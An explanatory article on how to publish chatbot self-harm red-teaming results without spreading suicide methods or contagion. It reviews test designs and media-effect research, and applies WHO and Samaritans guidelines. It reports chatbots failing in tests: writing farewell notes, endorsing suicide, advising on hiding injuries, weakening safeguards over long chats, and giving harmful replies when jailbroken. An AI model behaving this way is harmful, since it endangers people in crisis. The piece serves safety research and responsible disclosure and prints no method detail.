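# Publishing self-harm red-teaming results without creating contagion or a method guide

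## What a self-harm test of a chatbot produces, and who reads the results

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find and report its failures. One branch deals with suicide and self-harm (deliberate injury to oneself, with or without the wish to die). Researchers, charities and journalists pose as people at risk, or use software to do so, and record how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or another chatbot replies. They then have to publish their results, but the record of a failure may be dangerous to read, and some readers will be at risk themselves. Anyone who is struggling can call or text 988 in the United States, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, or look up a local service elsewhere in the international directory Find a Helpline.

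Many people in crisis talk to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent." OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the two figures to get over 1.35 million people a week. That total is a rough estimate. OpenAI warns that its rates may change materially, and conversations this rare are hard to count because a detector that catches most of them also flags some harmless ones. The 0.15% also excludes users who only hint at their state, and it doesn't measure how well ChatGPT responded, which is what testers want to know.

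*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) describes internal red-teaming that the public never sees, academic audits, assessments by child-safety groups, and newer frameworks for continuous monitoring. These efforts share no common benchmark. The paper is a primer for a March 2026 workshop of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics, media and civil society groups. Workshop participants broadly agreed that it is not enough for labs to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. The academic part of this work is still small. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases up to the end of 2025 and found 29 papers, 20 of them purely audits of how chatbots answer someone who discloses a risk.

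### How a test runs

A tester begins by choosing a persona's age, situation, level of risk, and way of disclosing that risk, whether openly or in hints. In the simplest design, the persona sends one message and the chatbot replies once. These single-turn tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they make the chatbot look safer than it is. Saltz and Leibowicz found that in many assessments, chatbots were highly accurate on single crisis messages but had trouble in longer conversations, where signs of danger may emerge gradually and safeguards weaken.

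Many testers therefore keep the conversation going, but for widely varying lengths. *DistressBench* (2026), a fixed set of test conversations with scoring rules, contains 299 single-turn tasks and 419 multi-turn ones, and 416 of the multi-turn tasks have exactly three user messages. In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published an evaluation with more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages, or about twenty per conversation.

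Transluce wrote 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately hard cases, and ran them against 77 variants of models from eight developers. Simulation avoids exposing real people in crisis, and it lets testers put the same user in front of an old model and a new one, a comparison they can't make with real users. Simulated people may not talk like real ones, so OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their own users' chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns, which it used to make its personas more lifelike.

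Human testers are slower but can examine the whole product. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from a unit of the US child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media, is based on more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. OpenAI had promised that the mode would alert parents to dangerous chats. The testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert came. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that one tester posed as a 13-year-old for 15 minutes, and that the team later tried half an hour and then an hour, still without an alert. Testers could not find a failure like this from the chatbot's replies alone, because it lies in the systems around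 the model.

Graders then score the conversations against a rubric, a list of things to look for that clinicians usually write or vet. The 2025 rubric from Santos and colleagues, as summarized by Saltz and Leibowicz, has five items: whether the chatbot acknowledges the risk, expresses concern, encourages the person to seek help, names a specific resource, and invites them to keep talking. Transluce chose 14 behaviors with a working group of more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are gray areas that came up during the work. Clinicians can't read 50,000 transcripts, so an automated judge applies the rubric and people check its labels.

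The grades are less reliable than the percentages suggest. Clinicians who rated replies as desirable or undesirable for OpenAI agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. *DistressBench* reports that clinicians' safety ratings of individual turns were unreliable, and that its ranking of models changes with the length of their replies. Readers who doubt a grade will want to see the text that was graded.

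### What the test leaves behind

A self-harm test of a chatbot produces numbers, such as a failure rate, and text. The failure rate doesn't teach anyone how to self-harm, but the text can, and the tests that push a chatbot hardest tend to produce the most dangerous text. Kelly and colleagues found few overtly harmful replies under ordinary conditions, while jailbreaking (tricking a chatbot out of its safeguards) easily led to problematic ones.

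Test prompts can be harmful to publish, even though they seem safer than the replies because a tester wrote them. A good persona prompt is a convincing first-person account of despair, and a reader in the same state may identify with it. Anyone can also paste a prompt that got past a safeguard into the same chatbot, or into another whose developer doesn't know about the problem.

Method detail is any information that makes an act of suicide or self-harm easier to choose, prepare or carry out. It includes instructions, but also comparisons, rankings and passing corrections, which can help someone choose a method. Method detail depends less on context than anything else in a transcript, so it is as usable in a journal's appendix as it was in the chat, and it remains usable after the developer has fixed the model.

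Encouragement covers replies that endorse suicide or self-harm, or treat the decision as reasonable. These replies are dangerous because of their tone. Chatbots write warmly and address the user as "you," so a person who reads the passage in a news story can take it as addressed to them. Transluce found almost no endorsement of suicide in the newest models, which may well make the remaining examples more tempting to quote.

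Farewell notes, and stories or poems about a user's own death, are harder to recognize as hazardous because they may not mention a method. Transluce found that recent models still sometimes write them, apparently because the models treat the request as a practical task. Publishing a polished note gives readers a template. It can also misleadingly present a death as explained and peaceful to a reader who is undecided about suicide.

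Help with concealment means advice on hiding injuries, plans or preparations from family, friends or clinicians. Publishing this advice teaches readers to shut out the people most likely to intervene, and people who self-harm without wanting to die can use it as easily as people who are suicidal.

Poor crisis referral is a far more common finding. Kelly and colleagues report that chatbots often needed several turns before they pointed to a crisis service or a professional, and did worst when the risk was moderate or ambiguous. A referral can also be too abrupt, and Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off the conversation may do harm by abandoning the user at a bad moment. Findings about referral are the safest to publish, though a careless account of them can leave the impression that helplines themselves are useless. Crisis services exist in most places, and the network Anthropic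 uses for the crisis banner in Claude spans more than 170 countries.

According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the Transluce evaluation, helpful and harmful behavior increasingly occur in the same response, so that a model urges the user to seek support and then supplies the farewell note anyway. A tester who publishes only the supportive part makes the chatbot look safe, but publishing the rest puts the note into circulation. Sorting whole transcripts into safe and unsafe piles won't work either, because a single reply can contain both kinds of material.

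### Who reads it

Developers need the most detail, including the exact prompts, model version, settings and time of the test, so they can reproduce a failure. They read these reports, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave Axios statements on the Transluce results. Anthropic said such reports give insight into where its safeguards hold up and where they can improve.

Regulators and lawyers read the results for evidence. Several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Florida has sued the company, and families have sued several developers over deaths that followed long exchanges with chatbots. These readers need findings that hold up when an opposing expert challenges them. Other researchers want much the same material as developers, plus the rubrics, so they can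 rerun the test on next year's models.

Journalists report the results to everyone else, sometimes before people have read the paper. Transluce's evaluation and the Axios story about it appeared on the same day. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported in TIME on research shared exclusively with the magazine. Most people will learn of a test through a headline and perhaps one quoted exchange.

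Bereaved families read the results with their own relatives' transcripts in mind. Laura Reiley's 29-year-old daughter died by suicide in 2025. NPR reports that months later, Reiley learned of a nearly 1,800-page log in which her daughter had told ChatGPT what she had kept from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Reiley, a journalist, and her husband chose not to sue, but she has told the family's story publicly to press the industry to change. A parent in her position may want every failure exposed and still find it unbearable to come across a verbatim harmful reply in the news.

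People at risk find papers through search engines, news alerts or friends' posts, and they read the same text as the regulator. Many of them also use chatbots, which gives them an ordinary reason to be interested. NPR cites one survey in which 3 in 10 US adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health, and a study that found as many as 1 in 5 teenagers and young adults doing so. Newsrooms already assume that people at risk read their coverage. NPR opens its story with a crisis line and Axios closes with one. Saltz and Leibowicz, writing for professionals, also advise their readers to take breaks. The number of people at risk who read test reports is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be zero, since more than a million ChatGPT users are in explicit crisis each week.

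### The dilemma

The main reason to publish is that only the developer can fix a commercial chatbot, and it may be slow to do so. Saltz and Leibowicz describe labs that work largely in isolation and share less because of legal sensitivities and competition. They also note that organizations may not collaborate until incidents reach the media. When a researcher keeps a failure private, users continue to encounter it, and parents continue to rely on an alert that does not arrive.

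Publishing only a conclusion is of limited help, because a developer can dispute it, as OpenAI did with the teen-mode test. Its spokesperson said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take hours to come into effect, and that most of the tests may have begun and ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough, that none had produced a timely alert, and that the only accounts to trigger any notification already contained weeks of sensitive conversations. (凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, sets out both positions.) An outsider cannot settle this without knowing when the testers linked each account, what they typed and when. Transluce released its transcripts, more than a million judging results, the personas and the rubrics so that others could scrutinize its work.

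However, publication exposes more people to the harmful replies. During the test, only the tester sees them, and the tester is safe and knows what they are. Anyone can read them once they are printed, including the kind of person the persona was meant to resemble. The developer may patch the model within days, while the article stays in search results for years. Users also have some reason to doubt a chatbot's description of a method, which may be wrong, but a researcher who prints it as an example of dangerous accuracy vouches for it. The tester could weigh the study's risks beforehand, whereas a reader harmed by the article never agreed to take part, and later improvements to the chatbot don't make up for that.

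People feared that published material could cause harm long before chatbots existed. The Werther effect, or suicide contagion, is a rise in suicides after certain kinds of media coverage. The Papageno effect is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after coverage of people who cope with a crisis. If both effects are real, a tester who withholds results to protect vulnerable readers also gives up a chance to help some of them.

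## How media coverage raises or lowers suicide risk

The Werther and Papageno effects are named after fictional characters. The hero of Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) dies by suicide, and people at the time reported more suicides among young men in Germany and across Europe. Papageno, in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* (1791), is about to end his life when three boys talk him out of it. In 1897, the sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation was too rare to change a society's suicide rate and that banning newspaper stories would be useless. In *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, Domaradzki (2021) traces the first statistical evidence against Durkheim to 1974, when David Phillips showed that suicides rose after the *New York Times* ran stories about suicide.

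Domaradzki reviewed 98 research articles on news, television and film. Of these, 69 found harm, 16 found no imitation, nine had mixed results and four found a protective effect. Counting studies this way gives weak and strong ones equal weight, and it doesn't show how many deaths coverage may cause or prevent. Researchers estimate that by pooling the studies' results in a meta-analysis.

### After a celebrity's death

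The main review is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, BMJ, 2020). It covers 31 studies that counted suicides in a population before and after news coverage, and bases its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. Most of the 31 are interrupted time series, in which researchers fit a model to past suicide counts, including trends and seasonal changes, and then check whether the count after the coverage differs from what the model predicts. The result is a rate ratio, where 1 means no change and 1.13 means 13% more suicides.

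In a pooled analysis of fourteen studies, suicides rose by 13% after a celebrity died by suicide (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over the following four weeks. Eleven studies counted only deaths by the method the celebrity had used, where the media had reported it, and found a pooled increase of 30% (18% to 44%). Five studies of general reporting, meaning anything in the news about suicide, found an increase of 0.2% for each additional article (-0.3% to 0.8%), which is compatible with no effect.

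The meta-analysis gives no absolute numbers because most of the studies didn't report how common suicide was beforehand. Suppose a country normally has 500 suicides in four weeks, 100 of them by the method a celebrity then uses. A 13% rise in suicides would mean 65 more deaths, with a confidence interval of 40 to 90. A 30% rise in suicides by the celebrity's method would mean 30 more deaths by that method, with an interval of 18 to 44. If both estimates held in this country, about 35 of the additional deaths would be by other methods, so the coverage would have done more than shift people from one method to another.

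The figure for general reporting is much smaller. The invented country has about 18 suicides a day, so a 0.2% increase is 0.04 deaths. But this ratio describes the effect of one article, usually on the next day, while the celebrity ratio describes the effect of a whole wave of coverage over the next month. If the effect multiplied with every article, which nobody has established, ten more articles could mean anything from 3% fewer suicides to 8% more. None of the pooled studies sorted articles by quality, so the average counts a detailed account of a death the same as an interview with someone who recovered.

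Even the celebrity figures warrant some caution. The studies are ecological, meaning they compare totals for whole populations, and nobody knows whether the people who died had seen the coverage. Results also varied widely between studies. The ratio was 1.17 for deaths of entertainers and 1.08 for deaths of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians few people would have recognized. The overall ratio fell to 1.10 when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the weaker studies, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the same actor.

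Publication bias is also a concern, because researchers who find nothing may never write up their results. The celebrity studies showed the usual sign of this, a shortage of results near zero, so the true rise may be smaller than 13%. The same-method studies didn't show this shortage. In an older review, *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, Sisask and Värnik (2012) found that only four of 56 papers reported no association, all from before 1990, and suspected that researchers don't report null results.

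After a popular American actor died by suicide in 2014, suicides rose by roughly 10% in the United States, Canada and Australia. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, ran the same kind of analysis there and published a null result. They counted 2,051 suicides over five months, where their model had predicted 1,949. That 5% excess wasn't statistically significant, but the study is still poor evidence that suicides didn't rise. Pitman and colleagues suggest that the actor may have been less popular in Britain or the press more restrained, but they had no analysis of British newspaper coverage, and they warn against concluding that British audiences are immune.

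### A method that nobody knew

The BMJ meta-analysis leaves out studies of newly emerging methods because a 30% increase in a method that almost no one uses is still very few deaths, and because such methods spread over years. The best-known case began in Hong Kong in 1998, when local newspapers reported in detail how a woman had died by a method previously unknown there. Within three years, the method grew from 0% to 25% of suicides there and became the second most common. It then spread to neighboring countries. Samaritans' *Guidance for reporting suicides involving novel methods* (2023) describes this case without naming the method.

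Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017), in *Media effects on suicide methods*, tried to measure how much the newspapers contributed. They used records of 6,958 suicides in Hong Kong between September 1998 and the end of 2005, and 6,308 articles about suicide deaths from four major newspapers. The new method accounted for 19.8% of the deaths, or nearly 1,400 people. Their model adjusted for unemployment, divorce and property prices, and allowed each death or article to raise or lower the expected number of later deaths and articles. On average, an article about the new method led to 0.56 more suicides by that method, mostly within a day or two, and an article about any other suicide led to 0.50 more suicides by the older methods. Over the whole period, articles about one group of methods had no significant effect on deaths by the other.

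These numbers are too large to take literally, because multiplying them by the number of articles would attribute almost half of the city's suicides to four newspapers. Deaths and articles may also cluster for reasons the model leaves out. The BMJ meta-analysis lists this study under general reporting, where the pooled effect of an additional article was close to zero. The effect's pattern is more informative than its size. It appeared even though most of the people in these stories were not famous, and it matched the method reported.

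Liu, Beautrais and colleagues (2007), in the *Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health*, found that deaths by older methods in Hong Kong and urban Taiwan did not fall correspondingly as the new method spread from 1997 to 2002. Samaritans report the same of several other cases. This suggests that the new method did not simply replace older ones among people who would have died anyway. Cheng and colleagues did find an apparent decline in older methods during the first years, so some people may have switched. Hong Kong was also going through a property crash, and later the SARS epidemic, and lower property prices were associated with more suicides.

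Hard times can explain why more people died, but not why a large share of them used a method that had been unheard of a few years earlier. People first had to learn of it from somewhere, and the newspapers had described it to the whole city. Word of mouth probably helped too, since in the model each death by the new method led to 0.12 more even without an article.

### Invented people

Chatbot tests portray fictional people, so the evidence on fiction is relevant too. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) identified 12 studies of films and television, six that counted suicides and six that counted attempts. Only two of the six studies that counted suicides were of reasonable quality, and both examined the same 2017 Netflix series about a 17-year-old girl's suicide. Their combined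 ratio was 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) for suicides in the United States and Canada among young people, the show's target audience.

Including the four weaker studies left the ratio at 1.18 but widened the interval to 1.00 to 1.40. The two better studies of suicide attempts gave a ratio of 1.33, with an interval of 0.84 to 2.09, which is consistent with either a fall or a large rise in attempts. There were also signs of publication bias. An earlier meta-analysis found no evidence of imitation after fiction, but Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it combined laboratory experiments with population studies, and combined suicides with symptoms of depression as outcomes.

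Fiction in general therefore hasn't been shown to cause suicides, but one series probably did harm. It showed the method explicitly, made asking for help look futile, and suggested that a suicide might have a good effect on other people, all of which critics had warned about beforehand. The older programs were more mixed. A British series from 1972, for example, centered on Samaritans volunteers, and only one of its 11 episodes ended in a suicide. Knowing that a character is invented doesn't seem to protect viewers enough when the story is harmful in other ways.

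### Identification, normalization and knowledge of a method

Researchers usually offer three explanations for the Werther effect. The differences matter here because a test report may trigger only one of the mechanisms they describe.

Identification means that readers see themselves in the person who died, or admire that person. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, distinguish vertical identification, with someone the reader reveres, from horizontal identification, with someone of the same age, sex or circumstances. The larger effect of entertainers' deaths fits vertical identification. Studies have also found no rise in suicides when the famous person was widely seen as a villain, which is hard to explain if exposure to a suicide story is enough to raise risk. Sisask and Värnik list several studies that fit horizontal identification, in which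 the additional deaths were concentrated among people of the same age or sex as the person in the news.

Normalization means that coverage makes suicide look like an accepted way of dealing with trouble. The effect is plausible, and social learning theory predicts it, since people learn many behaviors by watching others. However, it is the hardest of the three mechanisms to isolate. Method knowledge alone can't explain a rise in suicides by all methods, but the rise could come from normalization, identification or both.

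A report can teach readers about a method they had never heard of, as in Hong Kong, or remind them of a familiar one at a bad moment. Psychologists call the second effect cognitive availability. It must account for most of the 30% rise after celebrity deaths, because the analysis excludes emerging methods and most adults already know of the common ones. But the rise may also include people who identified strongly with a celebrity and copied the method for that reason. Hong Kong better separates the effect of learning about a method from that of identifying with the person who died, since the woman was a stranger to nearly everyone who read about her.

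### Coverage that helps

Niederkrotenthaler and his colleagues in Austria named the Papageno effect in a 2010 study of newspaper reports. As Hawley and colleagues summarize it, suicides rose after stories that dwelt on suicidal acts, death and hopelessness, and fell after stories of people who had got through a suicidal crisis. The study was ecological, like most studies of harmful coverage.

Hawley and colleagues looked for the same contrast in Toronto, using 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014. They classed 2,882 articles as harmful because these described either a celebrity's suicide or another person's suicide and its method. Only 355 counted as protective, which required something useful, such as an alternative to suicide, a message of hope or details of a service, and no mention of any attempt or death. Over the four weeks after publication, suicides rose or leveled off after the harmful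 articles and declined after the protective ones. The remaining 3,130 articles made little difference.

The result is neat, but the study design is fragile. Toronto's newspapers often ran harmful and protective articles in the same week, and the analysis treated each article as an independent event, so the same deaths could count toward both categories. The researchers also had to build the two categories from an earlier project's labels. The protective group is also small, which suggests that newspapers at the time ran few such articles.

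Trials give firmer evidence because they assign people to stories at random. In *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (2021), Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues assigned 172 adults, nearly all of them in hospital, to read an article about either someone who had mastered a crisis or an unrelated subject. They measured suicidal thoughts before, just after and a week later. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (2021), Braun, Till and colleagues used a similar design with 299 teenagers, who watched either a video of a boy getting help for suicidal thoughts or one unrelated to mental health. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) lists benefits from other experiments with documentaries, websites and feature films, but calls the effect of short social media posts an open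 question.

Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, pooled trials of such stories and concluded that they reduce suicidal thoughts in people who are already somewhat vulnerable. Results were consistent across trials, with no sign of publication bias. There was not enough evidence that the stories make people more willing to seek help. The trials were also too small to show whether fewer people die. Suicide is much rarer than suicidal thoughts, so detecting a difference in deaths would require an enormous number of participants.

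In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song named after the phone number of the national suicide prevention line. Writing in the BMJ, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) identified 34 days when the song drew strong public attention, around its release and two televised awards shows. Over those days, the line received 9,915 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%).

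The interval around the estimate of 245 runs from 36 to 453, so the true number could be small. In its summary of *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides*, the SPRC praises the study's design but notes that it can't establish cause. Nobody knows whether the people who called had heard the song, or whether those who would otherwise have died were among the callers. Still, an increase in calls to the number in the song's title is hard to attribute to coincidence.

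There is much more evidence for harm than for protection, and a good deal of both comes from the same researchers. Niederkrotenthaler is an author of the BMJ meta-analysis, the meta-analyses on fiction and on hopeful stories, the Toronto study and the song study. This overlap is no reason to dismiss the work, but independent groups repeating the Papageno studies would add more confidence than another paper from the Vienna researchers.

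### What carries over to a test in which nobody died

The 13% figure doesn't directly apply to a report of a chatbot test, because all the studies behind it begin with the real death of a famous person. No one dies in a chatbot test, and usually no one is in danger. The closest match in the BMJ meta-analysis is general reporting, which has a ratio of almost exactly 1. That is mildly reassuring about reports as a class, but the category is too mixed to settle the matter for any one report. It is more useful to ask what each mechanism needs in order to work.

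Of the ways coverage can raise suicide risk, spreading knowledge of a method has the fewest requirements. A reader only has to learn or recall the method, and a printed transcript can cause that whether the user in it was a real person or software. The Hong Kong readers didn't have to admire the woman in the news or resemble her. The only thing missing from a test transcript is a death, which would show readers that the method works, and a researcher who vouches for the reply's accuracy partly supplies that confirmation.

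Test reports may be worse than ordinary news in this respect. Sisask and Värnik found that newspapers favor dramatic and unusual methods over common ones. Red-teaming has a similar bias, because testers look for the most alarming reply a chatbot will give and have strong reasons to publish it. If that reply describes a method few people know about, the 30% figure doesn't apply. The closest precedent is then Hong Kong, where the evidence is a few cases with bad outcomes and no pooled estimate exists.

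News coverage can do harm even when it repeats facts that everyone knows. The same-method rise after celebrity deaths involved methods that were public knowledge long before, as did the effects of ordinary Hong Kong news stories on older methods. A news story also reaches people who weren't looking for the information, unlike a web page or a chatbot, which people have to seek out. The usual objection, that the information is already on the internet and the chatbot will give it to anyone who asks, is often true but is a poor reason to print a method.

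The Hong Kong method spread after detailed reports in newspapers that much of the city read. A technical appendix surely carries less risk, since it may have a few hundred readers, but the tester doesn't control where the text goes next. A journalist can copy the worst passage from a paper on the day it comes out.

Readers are unlikely to identify with aggregate results, such as a failure rate or Transluce's 50,000 conversations taken together. Identification becomes more likely when the tester plays a particular teenager, with an age, a school, a breakup and a way of talking, and the report follows that teenager through the chat. Horizontal identification requires the person portrayed to resemble people at risk. The Netflix studies suggest that readers don't need to believe the person exists.

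That argument has a gap, because the girl in the series dies, while a persona's test transcript generally breaks off in the middle of a crisis, with no death or recovery. Researchers have hardly studied such stories. In the Toronto study, an article about an unresolved crisis would normally have fallen into the large remaining group, and suicides barely changed after articles in that group. But the group also included reports of ordinary deaths that didn't mention a method, so we can infer little from it about unresolved crises. A detailed persona probably carries some risk, though less than a story about a real death, and nobody can say how much less.

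The situation changes when a news report pairs the test with a real death. Reporters have an obvious reason to do this, since families have sued chatbot developers and a lawsuit makes a test newsworthy. But an article that opens with a teenager's suicide and moves on to the test is a suicide story, even if its headline is about AI. All of the evidence on harmful coverage therefore applies to it, except the evidence on the added effect of fame. Readers of the same age can identify with the teenager. If the article also quotes method detail from the test, they may connect that detail with the death, even if the teenager did nothing of the kind.

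Normalization also applies to red-teaming results, but in a different form. In the usual account, readers learn from other people's suicides that suicide is something people do. A chatbot can't set that example because it doesn't die, but it can act as an adviser, and a quoted reply that calls suicide a reasonable decision explicitly presents it as acceptable. It is unknown whether this affects readers the way another person's death would. Statistics could also normalize suicide, though more weakly. The estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users a week are in explicit crisis is necessary background, but it can leave the impression that suicidal planning is a common response to trouble.

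All of this evidence is weak on self-harm without the wish to die, because the main studies count suicides and some count attempts. Domaradzki notes that media portrayals of non-suicidal self-injury can lead to more of it, and that adolescents and young adults, among whom it is most common, are also the most prone to imitation. It therefore seems wise to treat advice on injuring oneself or hiding the injuries as method detail, although the numbers above are for a different outcome.

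The protective effect is harder to bring into a test report because it depends on someone who was in crisis and got through it, and a test has no such person. The tester can't write a recovery for the persona without misreporting what happened in the chat. A report could include the story of a real person who has recovered, or explain what a good reply would have been and where people find help. The evidence is better for the real person's story. According to *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality*, personal accounts of recovery have clearer benefits than other prevention messages. In *The impact of educative news articles about suicide prevention*, Till, Tran and Niederkrotenthaler tested articles based on interviews with experts because it was unclear whether impersonal material helps in the same way. Most test reports are more like these articles than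 like personal accounts.

A test report could easily meet the Toronto definition of a protective article, which required only one useful element and no attempt or death. A report that explains how to support someone in crisis and leaves out real deaths would qualify. It would still qualify if it also printed method detail from a chatbot, since the Toronto researchers counted a method as harmful only when it came with a death. Their categories were made for newspapers, where a method nearly always belongs to somebody's story. Chatbot transcripts give methods without such a story, and the Hong Kong case suggests that a method can still do great harm without a sympathetic person attached.

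### No measurement yet

Applying this evidence to red-teaming results is an argument by analogy. The reviews cover news and fiction, and Domaradzki left out social media and the internet. None of them includes a study of what happens after someone publishes a chatbot's harmful replies. The reviews of media effects couldn't have included one, because they all appeared before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The one recent review is *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (2026), in which Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues examined whether guidelines change reporting and save lives. They found only three studies that had counted suicides.

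This gap would be hard to fill with the methods behind the celebrity figures. In the invented country with 500 suicides every four weeks, chance alone moves the count up or down by about 22. A celebrity's death adds 65, which stands out. If a widely read test report raised suicides by 1%, five more people would die, too few to notice in the national figures, so a study using these methods could easily find no effect.

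Trials are more promising. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read one of two versions of a test report, both without method detail. One version would follow a detailed persona, and the other would give only the failure rates and an account of good support. Researchers could then compare suicidal thoughts before and after reading, as the Papageno trials do. This would test identification, and perhaps normalization. It could not test knowledge of a method, the mechanism that carries over most directly to test reports, because no ethics committee should allow researchers to hand out method detail to see what happens.

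## What suicide-reporting guidelines ask, applied to a test report

Until someone runs such a trial, testers have to borrow their rules from guidelines for news about real deaths. The international guidelines are *Preventing suicide* (2023), which the World Health Organization (WHO) produced with the International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP). It lists six things to do and eight to avoid. It is meant mainly for journalists and editors, but also for everyone else who speaks publicly about suicide, and that includes researchers who publish chatbot tests.

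WHO wrote the list for news coverage, so applying it to a red-teaming report takes some interpretation. Most of the rules apply directly, but two conflict with how researchers normally present evidence, and two matter only when the report involves real people.

| WHO/IASP recommendation, shortened | What it means for a red-teaming report | How it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Say where to get help | Give one or two services that the tester has checked | Directly |
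| Teach accurate facts about suicide and prevention | Explain what a good reply would have contained | Directly |
| Report how people cope and seek help | Add a real person's recovery or a route to help, but never invent a recovery for the persona | Directly |
| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | Keep celebrities' deaths out of the introduction and out of published prompts | Only with real people |
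| Take care when interviewing bereaved people or people with lived experience | Ask before using someone's story, and let them read the passage first | Only with real people |
| Recognize that the work can affect media professionals | Look after the testers, raters, reviewers and editors who read transcripts | Directly |
| Don't make suicide the top story or repeat it unduly | Don't open with the worst reply or show it again in the abstract and figures | Conflicts with normal practice |
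| Don't describe the method | Leave method detail out of prompts, replies, appendices and file names | Directly |
| Don't name or describe the location | Remove places, including any that a persona mentions | Directly |
| Don't sensationalize, romanticize or normalize suicide | Hold quoted replies to this rule as well as the report's own wording | Directly |
| Don't reduce a suicide to one cause | Don't write that a chatbot caused a death, or that one event explains a persona's crisis | Directly |
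| Don't use sensational headlines | Describe the test and the failure in general terms | Directly |
| Don't use photographs, footage, recordings or links | Don't print screenshots of harmful output or link to the chats | Conflicts with normal practice |
| Don't report the details of a suicide note | Don't quote or closely paraphrase a farewell note that a chatbot wrote | Directly |

WHO is most concerned about details of the suicide method. Its examples of what to leave out include a product's brand name, the amount used and how the person got it. If an editor decides to mention a method anyway, WHO advises doing so only once, in general terms and in the middle of the story. A newspaper may need that exception because the way someone died is part of the news. A test report rarely needs it, because its finding is that the chatbot gave details of a method, and readers can understand that without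 learning the method.

WHO advises against printing final messages even when they are already public, because a news story reaches different people from those who first saw them. The same reason applies to notes in a test report, although testers are likely to argue that anyone could get the same text from the chatbot. WHO also warns that such messages can romanticize a suicide, lead readers to identify with the person who died, and distress the family. The first two concerns still apply to a note written for a test persona, which has no family.

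According to WHO, people who read a list of myths and corrections tend to remember the myths. A tester who quotes a chatbot's false claim about suicide and then refutes it may therefore spread the claim. A safer report states the fact and adds that some replies contradicted it.

WHO accepts that one factor may matter a great deal in a suicide, and objects only to presenting it as the whole explanation. This gives little support to developers who could use the rule against single causes to deny all responsibility for a death. A report can describe what a chatbot wrote to someone who later died, and what the family alleges, and still explain that suicide has several causes. The rule also applies to fictional users. If a persona's breakup directly causes a wish to die, a reader who has just been through a breakup may see suicide as the expected next step.

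Researchers have further duties when a report involves real people. WHO warns that reporters may learn things about a death that the family doesn't know. Chat logs make this more likely. WHO advises against approaching relatives until reporters can assume they know how the person died, and against ever interviewing children who have lost a parent to suicide. People who volunteer their stories may not foresee how wide publicity will affect them, so WHO asks reporters to discuss this with them beforehand. The same advice applies to someone who agrees to describe a recovery for a test report.

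### Screenshots, links and repetition

A screenshot is good evidence because it records the product, the wording and often the date, and it reassures readers that the tester didn't edit the reply. WHO's rule on pictures and links mainly concerns the scene of a suicide, so it doesn't strictly forbid a screenshot of a chat. But WHO's annex on digital media also advises against hyperlinks to suicidal material, and its rules on methods and suicide notes also apply to text in an image.

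Testers can show many failures without quoting the harmful sentence, which reduces the conflict with reporting guidelines. For example, they can print screenshots of the account settings, a reply that lacks a crisis line, or a parent's empty notification page. Linking to the conversation itself is harder to defend because some services let readers continue a shared chat, and this one's safeguards have already failed.

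Academic papers usually repeat their most striking result in the abstract, the introduction, a figure and the discussion. WHO discourages prominent and repeated stories about suicide because they are more likely to lead to imitation, and it warns that flooding a community with stories, even preventive ones, can do harm. These risks are a reason to avoid reprinting the same frightening reply each time, but researchers can still test new models and publish their failure rates.

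### Search terms, forums and placement

The helpline charity Samaritans revised its *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* in June 2026. The guidelines cover most of the same ground as WHO's and are more specific about the internet. Samaritans advises journalists not to mention or link to sites and forums that promote suicide, to keep comment sections closed, and to think carefully before sending a story as a push notification. It also warns that quoting online sources verbatim can be a problem. Samaritans has social media posts in mind, but a chatbot's reply is also an online source.

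The guidelines also prohibit describing a method as quick, easy, painless or effective. Testers can break this rule without naming a method. For example, writing that "the chatbot gave accurate instructions" tells readers that they can get reliable instructions from it.

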